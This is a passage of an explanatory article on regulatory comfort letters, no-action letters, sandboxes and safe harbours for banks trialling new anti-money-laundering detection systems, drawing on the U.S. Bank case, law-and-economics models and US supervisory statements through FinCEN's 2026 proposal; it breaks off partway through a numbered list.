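# Regulatory comfort letters and safe harbours for trialling new safety techniques

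## What is a regulatory comfort letter, and how does it differ from a safe harbour?

A regulatory comfort letter is an informal letter in which a regulator tells one firm that it does not intend to act against a plan the firm has described. A safe harbour is a provision that protects anyone who meets its stated conditions, and it is strongest when it is in a statute or rule. Both are assurances, used here to mean any statement by a regulator that it will not penalise stated conduct. Regulators have given assurances for decades, mostly about commercial transactions such as share sales and agreements between competitors. Some regulators now also offer them to firms that want to try a new way of finding problems in their own operations.

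A typical case comes from banking. US banks must monitor their customers' payments and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the money-laundering rules. Suppose a bank does this with software that raises an alert whenever a payment breaks one of a list of fixed rules. Its engineers build a machine-learning model that they expect to do better, and the bank tests it in a six-month parallel run, in which both systems check the same payments but the bank still relies on the old one. The new model flags a group of customers the old system had not flagged, and the bank's investigators conclude that several of them were laundering money.

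The test has taught the bank something useful, but it has also produced written evidence that the bank missed crimes it may have had a duty to report. The next bank examiner can read that evidence and may respond with a supervisory criticism, an adverse finding that the bank must answer but that falls short of a formal penalty. The regulator may also order a look-back, a review of past payments to find what else the old system missed. A bank that foresees this may decide not to run the test.

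### The trial, its failure and its findings

An assurance could protect this bank from the consequences of running the trial, of the trial failing, or of the trial revealing faults in the existing system. Wording that covers one of these may not cover the others.

Protection for running the trial means that the regulator will not object to the experiment itself, such as the bank feeding customer data into an unproven model or moving staff onto it. Protection for failure matters if the new model turns out worse than the old one. In a parallel run, a failure does little harm because the old system is still working, but if the bank had switched the old system off for some customers, the same failure would leave crimes unreported. Protection for findings covers what the trial reveals the old system missed. It is the hardest to give, because the misses happened before the trial began, and any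 that were violations would have been violations without it.

An assurance that covers a trial may not cover older problems that the trial uncovers. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which selected firms test a product or method, usually under adjusted rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, runs one that leaves the rules as they are and offers firms advice and some comfort about enforcement. In its *Sandbox terms and conditions*, the ICO tells participants that enforcement will not immediately follow if they inadvertently break data protection law "in developing or testing" their innovation. This covers a trial that goes wrong, but it does not obviously cover a breach in a firm's older systems that the testing brought to light. The ICO also expects participants to report any actual or potential breach at once, so a firm that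 wants to keep the assurance may have to report a breach that the assurance does not cover.

A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 raises a similar doubt. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), institutions that experiment responsibly with new technology in their anti-money-laundering programmes would not incur "any additional risk" of significant supervisory or enforcement action. The bank in the example would be protected for running its test, but it is less clear whether it would be protected if the test revealed what its old system had missed. A regulator could argue that the risk is not additional, because those misses always exposed the bank to action. The bank could reply that nobody would have known about them without the experiment.

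### The forms of assurance

Regulators give assurances in at least eight forms, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it covers | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or informal remark | An official, in a talk, press release or conversation | Nobody in particular | Nothing |
| Comfort letter | A regulator, often over one official's signature | The firm that asked | A full and accurate account of the plan |
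| No-action letter | Usually agency staff | The firm that asked, and sometimes others on very similar facts | A written account of the facts, to which the firm must then keep |
| Interagency statement | Several regulators jointly | All the firms they supervise | Usually only that firms manage the trial prudently |
| Published policy of enforcement discretion | One regulator | Any firm whose conduct fits the policy | Conduct within the policy's limits |
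| Waiver | A regulator with legal power to lift the rule | The applicant, or a whole class of firms | Conditions, and usually an end date |
| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator that runs the programme | Selected firms, for the project they applied with | A test plan, regular reports and cooperation |
| Safe harbour in a rule or statute | An agency by formal rule, or a legislature | Anyone who meets the conditions | Proof of meeting the conditions, but no application |

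The weakest form of regulatory comfort is little more than general encouragement. In December 2018, FinCEN and four banking agencies issued an interagency statement encouraging banks to try new ways of fighting money laundering. Sigal Mandelker, then a Treasury under secretary, added that officials wanted compliance staff to adapt just as criminals do (Nasdaq Verafin, *FinCEN and Federal Banking Agencies Encourage Banks to Innovate*, 2018). A bank could learn from her remark what the Treasury hoped for, but not what would happen to the bank if a test went badly. The interagency statement carries more weight because it guides the examiners of every agency that signed it, although it doesn't change the law.

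A no-action letter is more specific. In it, agency staff tell a firm that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts the firm has described. The firm must establish those facts. The Missouri Secretary of State's *Statement of Policy Regarding No-Action Determinations*, for instance, requires a firm that asks the state's securities regulator for a letter to send the relevant documents and a legal analysis of both sides of the question. Not every agency offers these letters. FinCEN published a report in June 2021 on whether to offer them and asked for comments a year later, and its *Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020* page lists no step after that.

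Enforcement discretion is a regulator's power to decide not to pursue a violation. When a regulator publishes a policy on how it will use that power, firms can rely on the policy without first writing to the regulator. *The Resurrection of the Comfort Letter* (Ünekbaş, 2022) describes how the European Commission did this early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Commission said that companies working together to relieve shortages of medicines and equipment would either raise no competition problem or fall outside its enforcement priorities, if their cooperation was necessary, temporary and proportionate.

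A waiver goes further because it lifts the obligation itself. It is formal permission not to comply with a particular rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. US anti-money-laundering rules call this exceptive relief. A waiver can cover a whole class of firms. For example, in August 2025 FinCEN issued an exemptive relief order ahead of new anti-money-laundering duties for investment advisers, and later issued a rule that moved the start of those duties from January 2026 to January 2028.

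The ranking is only rough, and sandboxes fit it worst. Some sandboxes include waivers. The ICO's does not: participants must go on complying with the law in full, and the ICO keeps its power to act against them. What they get is a promise that the ICO will talk to them before it decides on any action, and an expectation that action would be unlikely if they had

- looked for risks and mitigated them,
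- reported breaches immediately,
- followed the ICO's advice,
- stopped the processing at fault, and
- dealt with the ICO's concerns in good time.

The ICO made the same promise in its acceptance letter to the Gambling Commission, itself a regulator. Participants can also ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort" about the finished product when they leave the sandbox, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO Opens Beta Phase of Privacy Regulatory Sandbox* (2019). These assurances are much closer in legal strength to a comfort letter than to a safe harbour.

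Where a promise appears in a document also matters. The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that FinCEN's 2026 proposal puts many of its most important expectations, including those on innovation, in the preamble rather than the text of the rule. Examiners must apply the text, but it is uncertain how much weight they would give the preamble, so a bank could think it has a safe harbour when it has only a policy statement.

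### Where the terms come from

The no-action letter developed at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Legislative history of subsection 17(b), Securities Act of 1933* (Siegel, 1948), a staff memorandum, records an early example from 1939. The San Francisco Stock Exchange had arranged for its members to receive a service that described various stocks, and the question was whether anyone had to disclose the payment behind it. The SEC's General Counsel thought disclosure was the conservative course but "would not recommend any action" if the payment was not disclosed, and did not declare nondisclosure lawful. In a no-action letter, the staff still tell the firm what they would do and can leave the legal question unresolved.

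By 1968 a single division of the SEC was producing about 5,000 such letters a year, as the law professor William Lockhart found in *SEC No-Action Letters*. Most addressed whether a person who had acquired shares privately could sell them without first registering them with the SEC. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the answer depended on whether the holder had bought the shares "with a view to" distributing them to the public. The staff inferred the holder's intent at the time of purchase from later events. They would ordinarily refuse a director who wanted to sell after six months, because so quick a sale suggested that he had meant to sell all along. Someone who had held shares for just as long, but had since suffered a severe and unforeseeable financial loss, might get a letter. Other shareholders could not readily see how the staff had decided until late 1970, when the SEC adopted a policy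 of making the letters public.

In January 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 144, which replaced much of this inquiry into motive with objective conditions. For example, the company had to have kept certain information public for at least 90 days, and the holder had to sell through a particular kind of broker's transaction. A shareholder who met the conditions could sell without asking anyone, and the staff announced that they would stop issuing no-action letters on the resale of shares acquired after the rule took effect.

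The SEC's move from letters to a safe harbour on the same question shows how the two differ. To get a letter, each person had to apply, disclose their circumstances and wait for a judgement that covered only those circumstances. The SEC then replaced these individual judgements with a rule that applied publicly to everybody, which it could do because it had learned what typical cases looked like from thousands of requests. Meeting the rule's conditions did not guarantee protection, however. The SEC withheld it from anyone who technically met them as part of a plan to distribute shares to the public, and Lockhart thought that the definition of a broker's transaction had reintroduced the old question of motive.

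In Europe, the comfort letter began as a way to clear a backlog. From 1962 only the European Commission could exempt an agreement that restricted competition, so companies sent it their agreements, and by 1967 it had 37,450 cases waiting. A formal exemption required publication in every official language and consultation with an advisory committee. In the early 1970s the Commission's staff therefore began closing cases with a letter signed by a director, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999). The letter said either that the agreement fell outside the prohibition or that it qualified for exemption. Unlike an American no-action letter, it gave a view on the law, but it did not bind national courts. By 1999 the Commission was sending 150 to 200 of these letters a year and closing over 90% of notified cases informally,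 either by letter or by filing them.

The European Commission had a safe harbour alongside its comfort letters. Its block exemption regulations listed the features that a type of agreement, such as a franchise or a technology licence, needed in order to be exempt without individual assessment. The Commission credited these regulations with a considerable fall in the number of individual applications.

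Comfort letters lapsed when Regulation 1/2003 ended the notification system and left companies to assess their own agreements. The European Commission revived them in 2020 for the pandemic and revised its terms for them in 2022. It now calls them guidance letters, though journalists still used the old name for the first two issued under the new terms. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) reports that the Commission issued these two in July 2025. One concerned a plan to cut emissions in ports, and the other a group of car makers negotiating patent licences together.

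The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) requires a company to supply full information and its own legal assessment, and the Commission will not answer hypothetical questions. If the company withdraws its request, the Commission keeps the information and may use it to open a case. Under similar terms, a bank seeking comfort about the findings of a test would have to disclose them before it knew the regulator's answer.

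### A new product and a new detection method

Most sandboxes are for products. *The Guide to the Sandbox* describes the ICO's service for organisations creating products and services. The ICO supports only the product or service that the firm named in its application. That product or service must not have launched yet, or the firm must expect to expand it significantly.

A firm that tries out a new product can usually withdraw it if the trial goes wrong. The ICO's comfort relies on this, since one of its criteria is that the firm has stopped the processing at fault. But a new detection method serves a baseline duty, a legal obligation that continues to apply during the trial. The bank in the example can switch off its new model, but it cannot stop monitoring payments or disregard the customers the model flagged. Relief designed for a product can omit both matters, so an assurance for a detection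 trial has to settle how the bank will keep meeting its baseline duty during the test, and what the regulator will do about violations that the bank found only because it looked for them.

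## Why would a firm hold back from testing a better detector?

The bank in the earlier example might not test its better detector because the test would leave a written record of any violations it found. A regulator is more likely to discover violations that are on record, and it may punish them more severely if it can show that the firm knew about them.

US authorities used one bank's own tests against it in 2018. U.S. Bank had limited the number of alerts that its monitoring software could raise. To check whether the limits were sensible, staff investigated a small number of transactions that fell outside them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, these tests regularly showed that the bank should have filed suspicious activity reports on more than 25% of the transactions tested, and sometimes on as many as 80%. In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned a superior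 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the results obliged the bank to investigate more alerts. The bank kept the limits and stopped the tests. FinCEN (2018) concluded that the bank had wilfully violated its duties, and cited the tests as proof that the limits had left thousands of suspicious transactions unreported. The bank's penalties came to $613 million.

The law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) reports that U.S. Bank stopped the tests because it lacked the resources to investigate more alerts, so the case does not prove that fear of liability ended them. The authorities also penalised the bank for ignoring what it had found rather than for testing. Still, a compliance officer at another bank could reasonably conclude that test results a bank lacks the resources to act on are worse than no results.

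The risk can also be personal. FinCEN later penalised a U.S. Bank official whom subordinates and regulators had warned about the caps. A manager who approves a trial may therefore be weighing a personal penalty against benefits that would go mostly to the bank.

### When a trial is worth running

A simple rule describes the choice for a firm that cares only about its own profits, whether it is a bank or an AI lab. The firm should run the trial if

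B − C > qL

where B is the value of the better detector to the firm, C is the cost of the trial, q is the chance that the trial's findings bring an enforcement action, and L is the cost of that action.

Suppose the new model in the earlier example would be worth $10 million to the bank, the trial would cost $2 million, and an enforcement action would cost $40 million (all invented figures). Before any legal risk, the trial is worth $8 million. If the bank puts q at 0.3, the expected cost of enforcement is $12 million, and the trial loses $4 million on average. If q is 0.05, the expected cost is $2 million, and the trial gains $6 million on average. The bank breaks even when q is 0.2, since a fifth of $40 million is $8 million.

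An assurance works by lowering q or L, though neither has to reach zero. If a promise persuades the bank to halve its estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.15, the trial goes from losing $4 million to gaining $2 million. Because the bank acts on its own estimate, a regulator that would never punish such findings can still put banks off testing if they think it might. When FinCEN announced the penalty on the U.S. Bank official, it said that it encourages innovation but that "technology must be used properly", which is too vague for a bank to work out q.

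Strictly, q should include only enforcement that the trial itself would cause. If an examiner is about to find the old system's misses anyway, the trial adds little risk of a penalty. B leaves out most of what the public gains, since a money launderer whom the new model catches may never have cost the bank anything. A trial can therefore be well worth running for society even when the bank expects to lose by it.

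The rule takes q and L as given, but both depend on how the law treats a firm that looks for its own violations. Three papers on the economics of law enforcement examine that question.

### How monitoring can raise a firm's liability

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, studied companies whose employees break the law. Under strict vicarious liability, a company is liable for its employees' misconduct however hard it tried to prevent it. Their model assumes that the company maximises profit, that monitoring cannot stop all misconduct, and that the government has some chance of obtaining whatever the company finds, for instance by subpoena.

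Monitoring then both lowers and raises the company's expected liability. It lowers liability because employees who expect to be caught commit fewer wrongs, and raises it because the government becomes more likely to learn of the wrongs they still commit. Arlen and Kraakman call the first the deterrent effect and the second the liability enhancement effect.

In their worked example, the second effect is larger. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong and the government detects each wrong with a probability of 1/5, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit a wrong, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. The company is therefore better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two wrongs. A heavier fine gives it even more reason not to monitor,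 because the extra half-fine it expects to pay is larger.

The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring instead cuts the wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection only to 1/3, the company expects to pay two-thirds of a fine rather than a whole one. That gives it some reason to monitor, but too little. If the fine equals the harm from one wrong divided by the 1/3 probability of detection, monitoring saves the company an amount equal to the harm from one wrong while sparing society the harm from three.

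A bank's position differs from this model because the launderers are its customers, and the bank's own offence is failing to report them. The same reasoning still applies, and it gives the bank even more reason to avoid a trial that would uncover old misses. A better detector may prevent future failures to report, but it cannot undo past ones. Arlen and Kraakman likewise argue that investigating past misconduct cannot deter a wrong that has already happened, but does increase the company's expected liability for it. A trial's findings about the past therefore have only the liability enhancement effect.

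Their remedy is to make the penalty depend on whether the company did its duty. Suppose a company that monitors properly escapes liability, and the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. In the first example, a company that does not monitor expects to pay one fine, which is more than monitoring would cost, so it monitors. Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer a version in which the company faces a high penalty by default and a lower one if it has monitored, investigated and reported as it should. Even the lower penalty makes it bear the full cost of the harm.

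This remedy requires courts or regulators to know what proper monitoring is. If courts or regulators are unsure, or companies can't be sure what they will decide, companies may monitor too much or too little even when the decisions are right on average. Arlen and Kraakman expect the difficulty to be greatest where an industry has no standard monitoring technology. A bank trying out a new kind of detector is almost by definition in that situation.

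They also considered a rule closer to an assurance, which would bar the authorities from using a company's own findings against it. In theory this removes the liability enhancement effect, but they wrote that it "strains credulity" that companies would report misconduct believing officials would ignore what they had just learned.

### Discounts for reporting

Regulators can also offer a smaller penalty to anyone who comes forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the discount should be. In its basic model, someone who chooses to commit a harmful act and keeps quiet is examined with probability p and, if examined, pays a sanction s. Someone who reports the act pays a fixed sum r and avoids examination. A person who cares only about the expected cost will report if r is no more than p times s. For example, if the full penalty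 were $40 million and the chance of examination were 20%, a firm would report if the reduced penalty were $8 million or less.

If the regulator sets r at exactly ps, a person deciding whether to commit the act faces the same expected penalty as before. The regulator therefore deters as many people as it did without the discount, and saves the cost of examining those who report. Risk-averse people also benefit, because they swap an uncertain penalty for a known one. The advantage can disappear if reports are expensive to process.

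In this model, a person who reports still faces a penalty, r. If r were zero, anyone could commit the act, report it and lose nothing. The model therefore doesn't support promising no penalty at all, at least for conduct that the promise could encourage.

The model also assumes that people know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some do not, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. A bank that has not yet tested its new model likewise does not know what it has missed, which limits what a discount for reporting can achieve. Suppose that testing raises the chance of a $40 million penalty for old misses from 15% to 30%. The bank's expected penalty is $6 million if it does not test and $12 million if it does. The regulator now offers to settle any reported misses for $10 million. A bank that has already tested will accept, since $10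 million is less than $12 million. A bank that has not tested still has a reason not to, since testing would raise its expected bill from $6 million to $10 million.

### Firms that must look before they know

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyses this case. It begins with the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, at considerable cost and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state's environmental regulator, which would never have known of the violations without the review, used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

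In the model, a firm first decides whether to pay for an investigation. If it does, it learns exactly what harm it is causing and then decides whether to fix it. The regulator is always more likely to discover the harm if the firm has investigated, because an investigation leaves documents and creates potential whistleblowers. The firm cares about its costs and fines but not about the harm itself.

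Ordinary liability gives a firm too little reason to investigate harms, partly because some cost more to fix than the damage they do. If the firm investigates one of these, the harm remains and the firm is more likely to be fined for it. This is the fear companies usually voice.

The other reason is that investigating can make a firm more likely to be caught. To make an informed firm fix its problems whenever that is worthwhile, the regulator has to set the fine so that the firm's expected payment equals the harm. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of detection is 30% for a firm that has investigated and 15% for one that has not, so the fine must be about 3.3 times the harm. A firm that has not investigated then expects to pay for only half the harm it causes, and it would lose that saving by investigating. A negligence rule, which fines firms only for harms that were worth fixing,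 deals with the first problem but leaves the second.

Pfaff and Sanchirico would set a lower fine for a firm that had investigated. With the same figures, it would pay about 3.3 times the harm if caught, compared with about 6.7 times for a firm that had not investigated. Each firm's expected fine would then equal the harm it caused, so investigating would no longer raise its expected fine. The lower fine would apply even if the firm had neither fixed nor disclosed what it found.

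A regulator often cannot see whether a firm has investigated, so the paper proposes three indirect signs:

- **How the regulator found the violation.** If it relied on documents from the firm's own investigation, it would charge less. In the paper's example, 70% of the investigating firms that are caught are caught through such documents, compared with 20% of the others. A fine of eight times the harm for violations found without documents then balances a much smaller fine for those found with them. The paper gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but its equations require one and a third times the harm.
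- **Whether the firm disclosed it.** A firm that discloses would pay only the harm. In the bank example above, this means settling for $6 million instead of $10 million, and at that price testing no longer raises the bank's expected bill. One danger is that firms will disclose minor faults to draw attention away from serious ones.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed it.** The regulator would add a penalty for harms that the firm would have fixed if it had looked. This makes ignorance more expensive, whereas an assurance makes knowledge cheaper.

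A detection trial is easier to observe than many internal investigations. A bank can show an examiner the plan and results of a parallel run, so a regulator could tie lower penalties directly to the trial. The regulator would find it harder to distinguish a serious trial from one the bank had designed to find very little.

### When a promise is too wide

An assurance can also weaken a firm's reasons to maintain its existing safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bank can spend $3 million maintaining its old system during the trial. This reduces the chance of a failure that the regulator would punish from 20% to 10%. With a penalty of $40 million, the maintenance saves an average of $4 million in penalties, leaving the bank $1 million ahead.

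Now suppose the regulator tries to encourage the trial by promising to halve the penalty for any failure while it lasts. A failure would then cost the bank $20 million, so the upkeep would save only $2 million on average but still cost $3 million. A bank that looked only at these sums would stop paying for the upkeep, raising the chance of a failure from 10% to 20%. The public would be relying on a worse detector while the promising new one was being tested.

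The harm comes from the words "any failure". If the promise covered only what the trial revealed about the past, the bank would still face the full $40 million for neglecting its old system, and the upkeep would still be worth $4 million. Even with this narrower promise, a bank that expects to be forgiven for its mistakes if it runs a trial later has less reason to avoid them now. A regulator could reduce this problem by limiting the promise to misses that happened before it was announced, because the promise cannot have encouraged those.

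Critics of protection for environmental audits raised much the same objection. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* recounts that environmental groups called many of these protections a free pass for polluters. The legal scholar David Dana argued that immunity would weaken firms' incentives to prevent and fix violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico replied that a regulator could encourage investigation without this side effect by raising fines for firms that did not investigate. Arlen and Kraakman agreed with Dana that firms would put relatively more effort into auditing, but thought this desirable because firms were auditing too little. Finding out how firms actually responded requires field evidence, which these models do not provide.

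### What an assurance does not remove

A promise about enforcement does not cover the cost of the trial. If the parallel run in the first example cost $11 million instead of $2 million, the bank would lose $1 million even if q were zero. Much of the cost is likely to be staff time, because someone has to investigate the alerts from both systems. At U.S. Bank, the 2009 memo described staff as "stretched dangerously thin" with only one system running.

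Some banks are looking for cheaper ways to test. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, discusses the move to newer methods in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*. According to Comsure, a compliance consultancy, the group recommends testing new systems in a controlled environment instead of running them beside the old ones. This may lower C but not necessarily q, since a test on stored payments can reveal old misses just as a parallel run can.

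Private lawsuits are another risk, and a regulator usually cannot promise protection from them. A bank's customers or shareholders are not parties to its comfort letter, and a report showing what the old system missed could help them prove a claim. The risk is especially high in the United States. Cox (1997), in *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct*, points to class actions, which combine many claims, and to contingency fees, which shift the risk of losing from the claimant to the lawyer. Legislatures can give more protection than regulators. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of privilege for companies' environmental audits, and these laws generally kept the reports out of civil cases as well as government ones. Arlen and Kraakman objected that such a privilege also hides evidence against the individuals responsible.

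Harm to reputation is harder to measure. Arlen and Kraakman observe that the market in effect imposes strict liability, because customers and investors may punish a company for misconduct that comes to light, however diligently the company looked for it. A regulator's assurance would not stop them. But the U.S. Bank case suggests that the harm may sometimes be small. On the morning the authorities announced $613 million in penalties, the company's shares were down only 0.2%, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have expected the news and share prices may not reflect a slower loss of customers.

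Finally, a firm may fear that a successful trial will become the new minimum standard. The U.S. Bank memo describes a version of this, in which a regulator would treat the bank's test results as a reason to demand more investigations. The duty-based penalties that Arlen and Kraakman recommend could add to the fear, because a trial shows regulators what good monitoring can achieve, and they may then expect it of every firm. An assurance that ends with the trial would not help, because the bank might still have to run the new model permanently, with enough investigators to handle its alerts, even if it would rather drop it. Allowing for this could put B well below $10 million in the first example.

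## What have US bank supervisors promised about testing new detection systems?

US banks have two separate duties that a trial can affect. Under the programme duty, a bank must run an anti-money-laundering programme with written controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Under the reporting duty, it must tell FinCEN about suspicious transactions. The bank's monitoring software might raise an alert over a string of cash deposits just below the amount that banks must report automatically. An investigator then studies the customer's activity and either closes the alert or prepares a suspicious activity report. The bank must generally file a report when the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve money laundering or certain other crimes. It usually has 30 days to file after it detects the relevant facts.

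A trial does not suspend the reporting duty. The bank in the running example has to report the launderers its new model found, even if it later abandons the model. Those reports also show what the old system missed, which is the problem supervisors' promises address.

### The joint statement of December 2018

US bank supervisors made their fullest promise in the *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. FinCEN issued it on 3 December 2018 with four federal supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Davis Polk's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue Joint Statement on Innovation in BSA/AML Compliance* describes it as the second statement from a government working group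 on improving the money-laundering rules. The first explained how banks could share compliance resources.

The agencies said that pilot programmes "in and of themselves" should not lead to supervisory criticism, even if they prove unsuccessful. Criticism here includes even the mildest adverse finding an examiner can make. Examiners can still criticise how a bank conducts its pilot, for example if it moves so many investigators to the new model that nobody reads the old system's alerts. The agencies wrote "should not" rather than "will not", but a bank that ran a careful pilot would still have a good answer to an examiner who criticised it merely for experimenting.

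The agencies were much more cautious about the findings of a trial. They said supervisory action "will not necessarily" follow if a pilot exposes gaps in a bank's compliance programme. Read literally, this rules out only automatic action, so the agencies could act against nine banks out of ten without breaking their promise. The bank in the earlier calculation needed the chance of enforcement to be below 0.2 for its trial to be worthwhile, but the agencies committed only to a chance below 1.

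The next clause is more useful because it describes how examiners will reason. The agencies promised that if a bank tests an AI monitoring system and finds suspicious activity that its existing processes would have missed, they will not "automatically assume" that those processes are deficient. They also promised to assess those processes independently of the pilot's results.

Without such a promise, almost any successful trial would count against the bank that ran it, because a better detector finds more and the extra findings would be treated as proof that the old system was deficient. An independent assessment avoids judging the old system in hindsight. The examiner would ask whether the old rules suited the bank's customers, whether staff had reviewed the alert thresholds and whether investigators had worked through the alerts. If so, the bank could have met its programme duty even though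 its new model found launderers that the old system missed.

The promise does not stop examiners from reading the pilot's results or reviewing the old system because of them. It also does not mention look-backs, which may be the most expensive consequence of an awkward finding. The promise would probably not have helped U.S. Bank, because an examiner could have faulted the bank's limits on alerts without relying on any trial.

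Two further clauses address the fear that a new method will become the minimum standard. The agencies said that adopting innovative approaches would not bring additional regulatory expectations. They also promised not to penalise a bank that keeps an effective programme but chooses not to innovate, a point the Federal Reserve (2018) included in its announcement. These clauses would reassure a bank in 2018 that it did not have to buy a rival's software immediately after the rival's successful trial, but they offer less reassurance over a decade because examiners' idea of an effective programme is likely to change as better tools become common.

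Banks must still meet their existing obligations during a pilot, and the statement describes pilots that run in conjunction with existing processes. Running a new model in parallel with the current system fits that description. A bank that used only the new model for some customers would have a much weaker claim to the agencies' assurances.

Neither the Department of Justice, which took part in the U.S. Bank case, nor any state regulator signed the statement. The statement has no application process and does not define a pilot. A bank can therefore use it without asking anyone, but has no written confirmation that its trial qualifies.

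Some of the hedging was probably unavoidable. The agencies were addressing every bank they supervised, including some with badly neglected systems, and an unconditional promise not to act on gaps found in a pilot would have let those banks excuse years of neglect by starting one. But the agencies could have been more specific, for instance by naming the kinds of gap that would not lead to supervisory action.

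### The 2020 Act and the guidance on model risk

Congress endorsed the same aim in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. One of its purposes is to "encourage technological innovation and the adoption of new technology" against money laundering. In an explanatory statement quoted by FinCEN (2026), lawmakers complained that the existing framework was designed for "aging, decades-old technology". The Act also ordered FinCEN to study no-action letters. But the Act's statement of purpose does not specify how examiners should treat the results of a pilot, and a bank could not rely on it as a defence.

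In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a wrong model or misuses a model. The guidance called for checks such as independent validation. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Federal Banking Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management Practices* (2021) reports that firms told the agencies applying the guidance to systems for detecting money laundering might hold back the adoption of new ones. A bank will test fewer models if it must fully validate every version of an experimental model before using it.

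The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC responded on 9 April 2021 with a joint statement on how the 2011 principles related to these systems. The Federal Reserve circulated it as the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). The statement gave banks less freedom than it might have seemed to. A legal commentary from the time, Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, noted that the statement might not be legally binding but the programme duty was. It added that a regulator "could easily determine" that a bank had breached that duty by using an automated monitoring system without proper review, testing and validation.

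The 2021 statement no longer stands. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, and the cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the 2021 statement among the superseded documents. *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026), by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, notes that nothing specific to money laundering took its place, so the general guidance now applies to banks' monitoring models.

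This may not have been what FinCEN wanted. A week earlier, it had published its view that model-risk guidance could be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to illicit finance, and said it would work with the banking agencies on the problem. The new guidance is gentler than the old, however. The FDIC's announcement, *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026), promised that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". That promise is firmer than anything the agencies wrote about pilots in 2018, but it covers only departures from the guidance. A bank that puts an untested monitoring system into service can still breach its duty to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme.

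The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, although banks are likely to experiment most in these areas. The OCC's explanation is that both are novel and changing quickly. FinCEN, however, names generative AI among the techniques it encourages banks to consider. A bank that tests a language model to review alerts therefore has FinCEN's encouragement but no guidance from its own supervisor on how to validate the model.

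### The sentence on experiments in FinCEN's 2026 proposal

On 7 April 2026, FinCEN announced a proposed rule that would rewrite the programme duty for 11 kinds of financial institution, from banks to casinos. The proposal, published in the Federal Register three days later, replaces one from 2024 that FinCEN withdrew.

The new proposal contains the promise mentioned earlier, that institutions which "responsibly experiment with innovative technologies" in their anti-money-laundering programmes "will not incur any additional risk" of a significant supervisory action or an enforcement action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". Morrison Foerster told clients that the proposed rule "explicitly states" this and gives institutions "significant protection".

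The sentence is in the preamble, however, not in the rule itself. It appears on pages 18712 and 18713 of the Federal Register, where FinCEN discusses what makes a programme effective. The proposed text for banks starts 40 pages later and does not include it. If FinCEN adopted the rule as drafted, the sentence would only explain the agency's thinking. FinCEN describes its encouragement of innovation as "building on longstanding guidance" and cites the 2018 joint statement, so it evidently still regards the older promises as current.

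The new sentence is firmer than the 2018 statement in one respect, since FinCEN wrote "will not" instead of "should not", but it protects less in others. It covers only major actions, whereas the 2018 statement extended to supervisory criticism of any kind. It does not mention failed trials, so an examiner could decide in hindsight that a failed trial had not been responsible. Above all, it protects the use of new technology but does not address what the technology finds. An action over past detection failures would not be "solely based on" the use of a new model, even if that model had revealed them.

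### The limit on major actions against banks

Protection for findings would have to come from a separate provision in the proposed rule. Under that provision, a bank that has properly established its programme would face an enforcement action or a significant supervisory action over the programme duty only if it had a "significant or systemic failure" to implement the programme. The provision is meant to keep examiners from escalating isolated or technical faults. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in October 2025 of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in supervision.

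The proposal defines an enforcement action as any formal or informal step by FinCEN to penalise or remedy a violation, including a fine or a consent order. It defines a significant supervisory action as a written finding that identifies a problem, specifies what the bank must correct and contemplates significant or programme-wide remedies. An order to conduct a large look-back would probably qualify. Examiners' observations, suggestions and informal comments would not, so examiners could still make them about any fault, however small.

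For the bank in the running example, three things would decide whether the limit applied:

1. **The design of the old programme.** If its controls were never reasonably designed for the bank's risks, the bank had not properly established a programme, and the limit would give it no protection.
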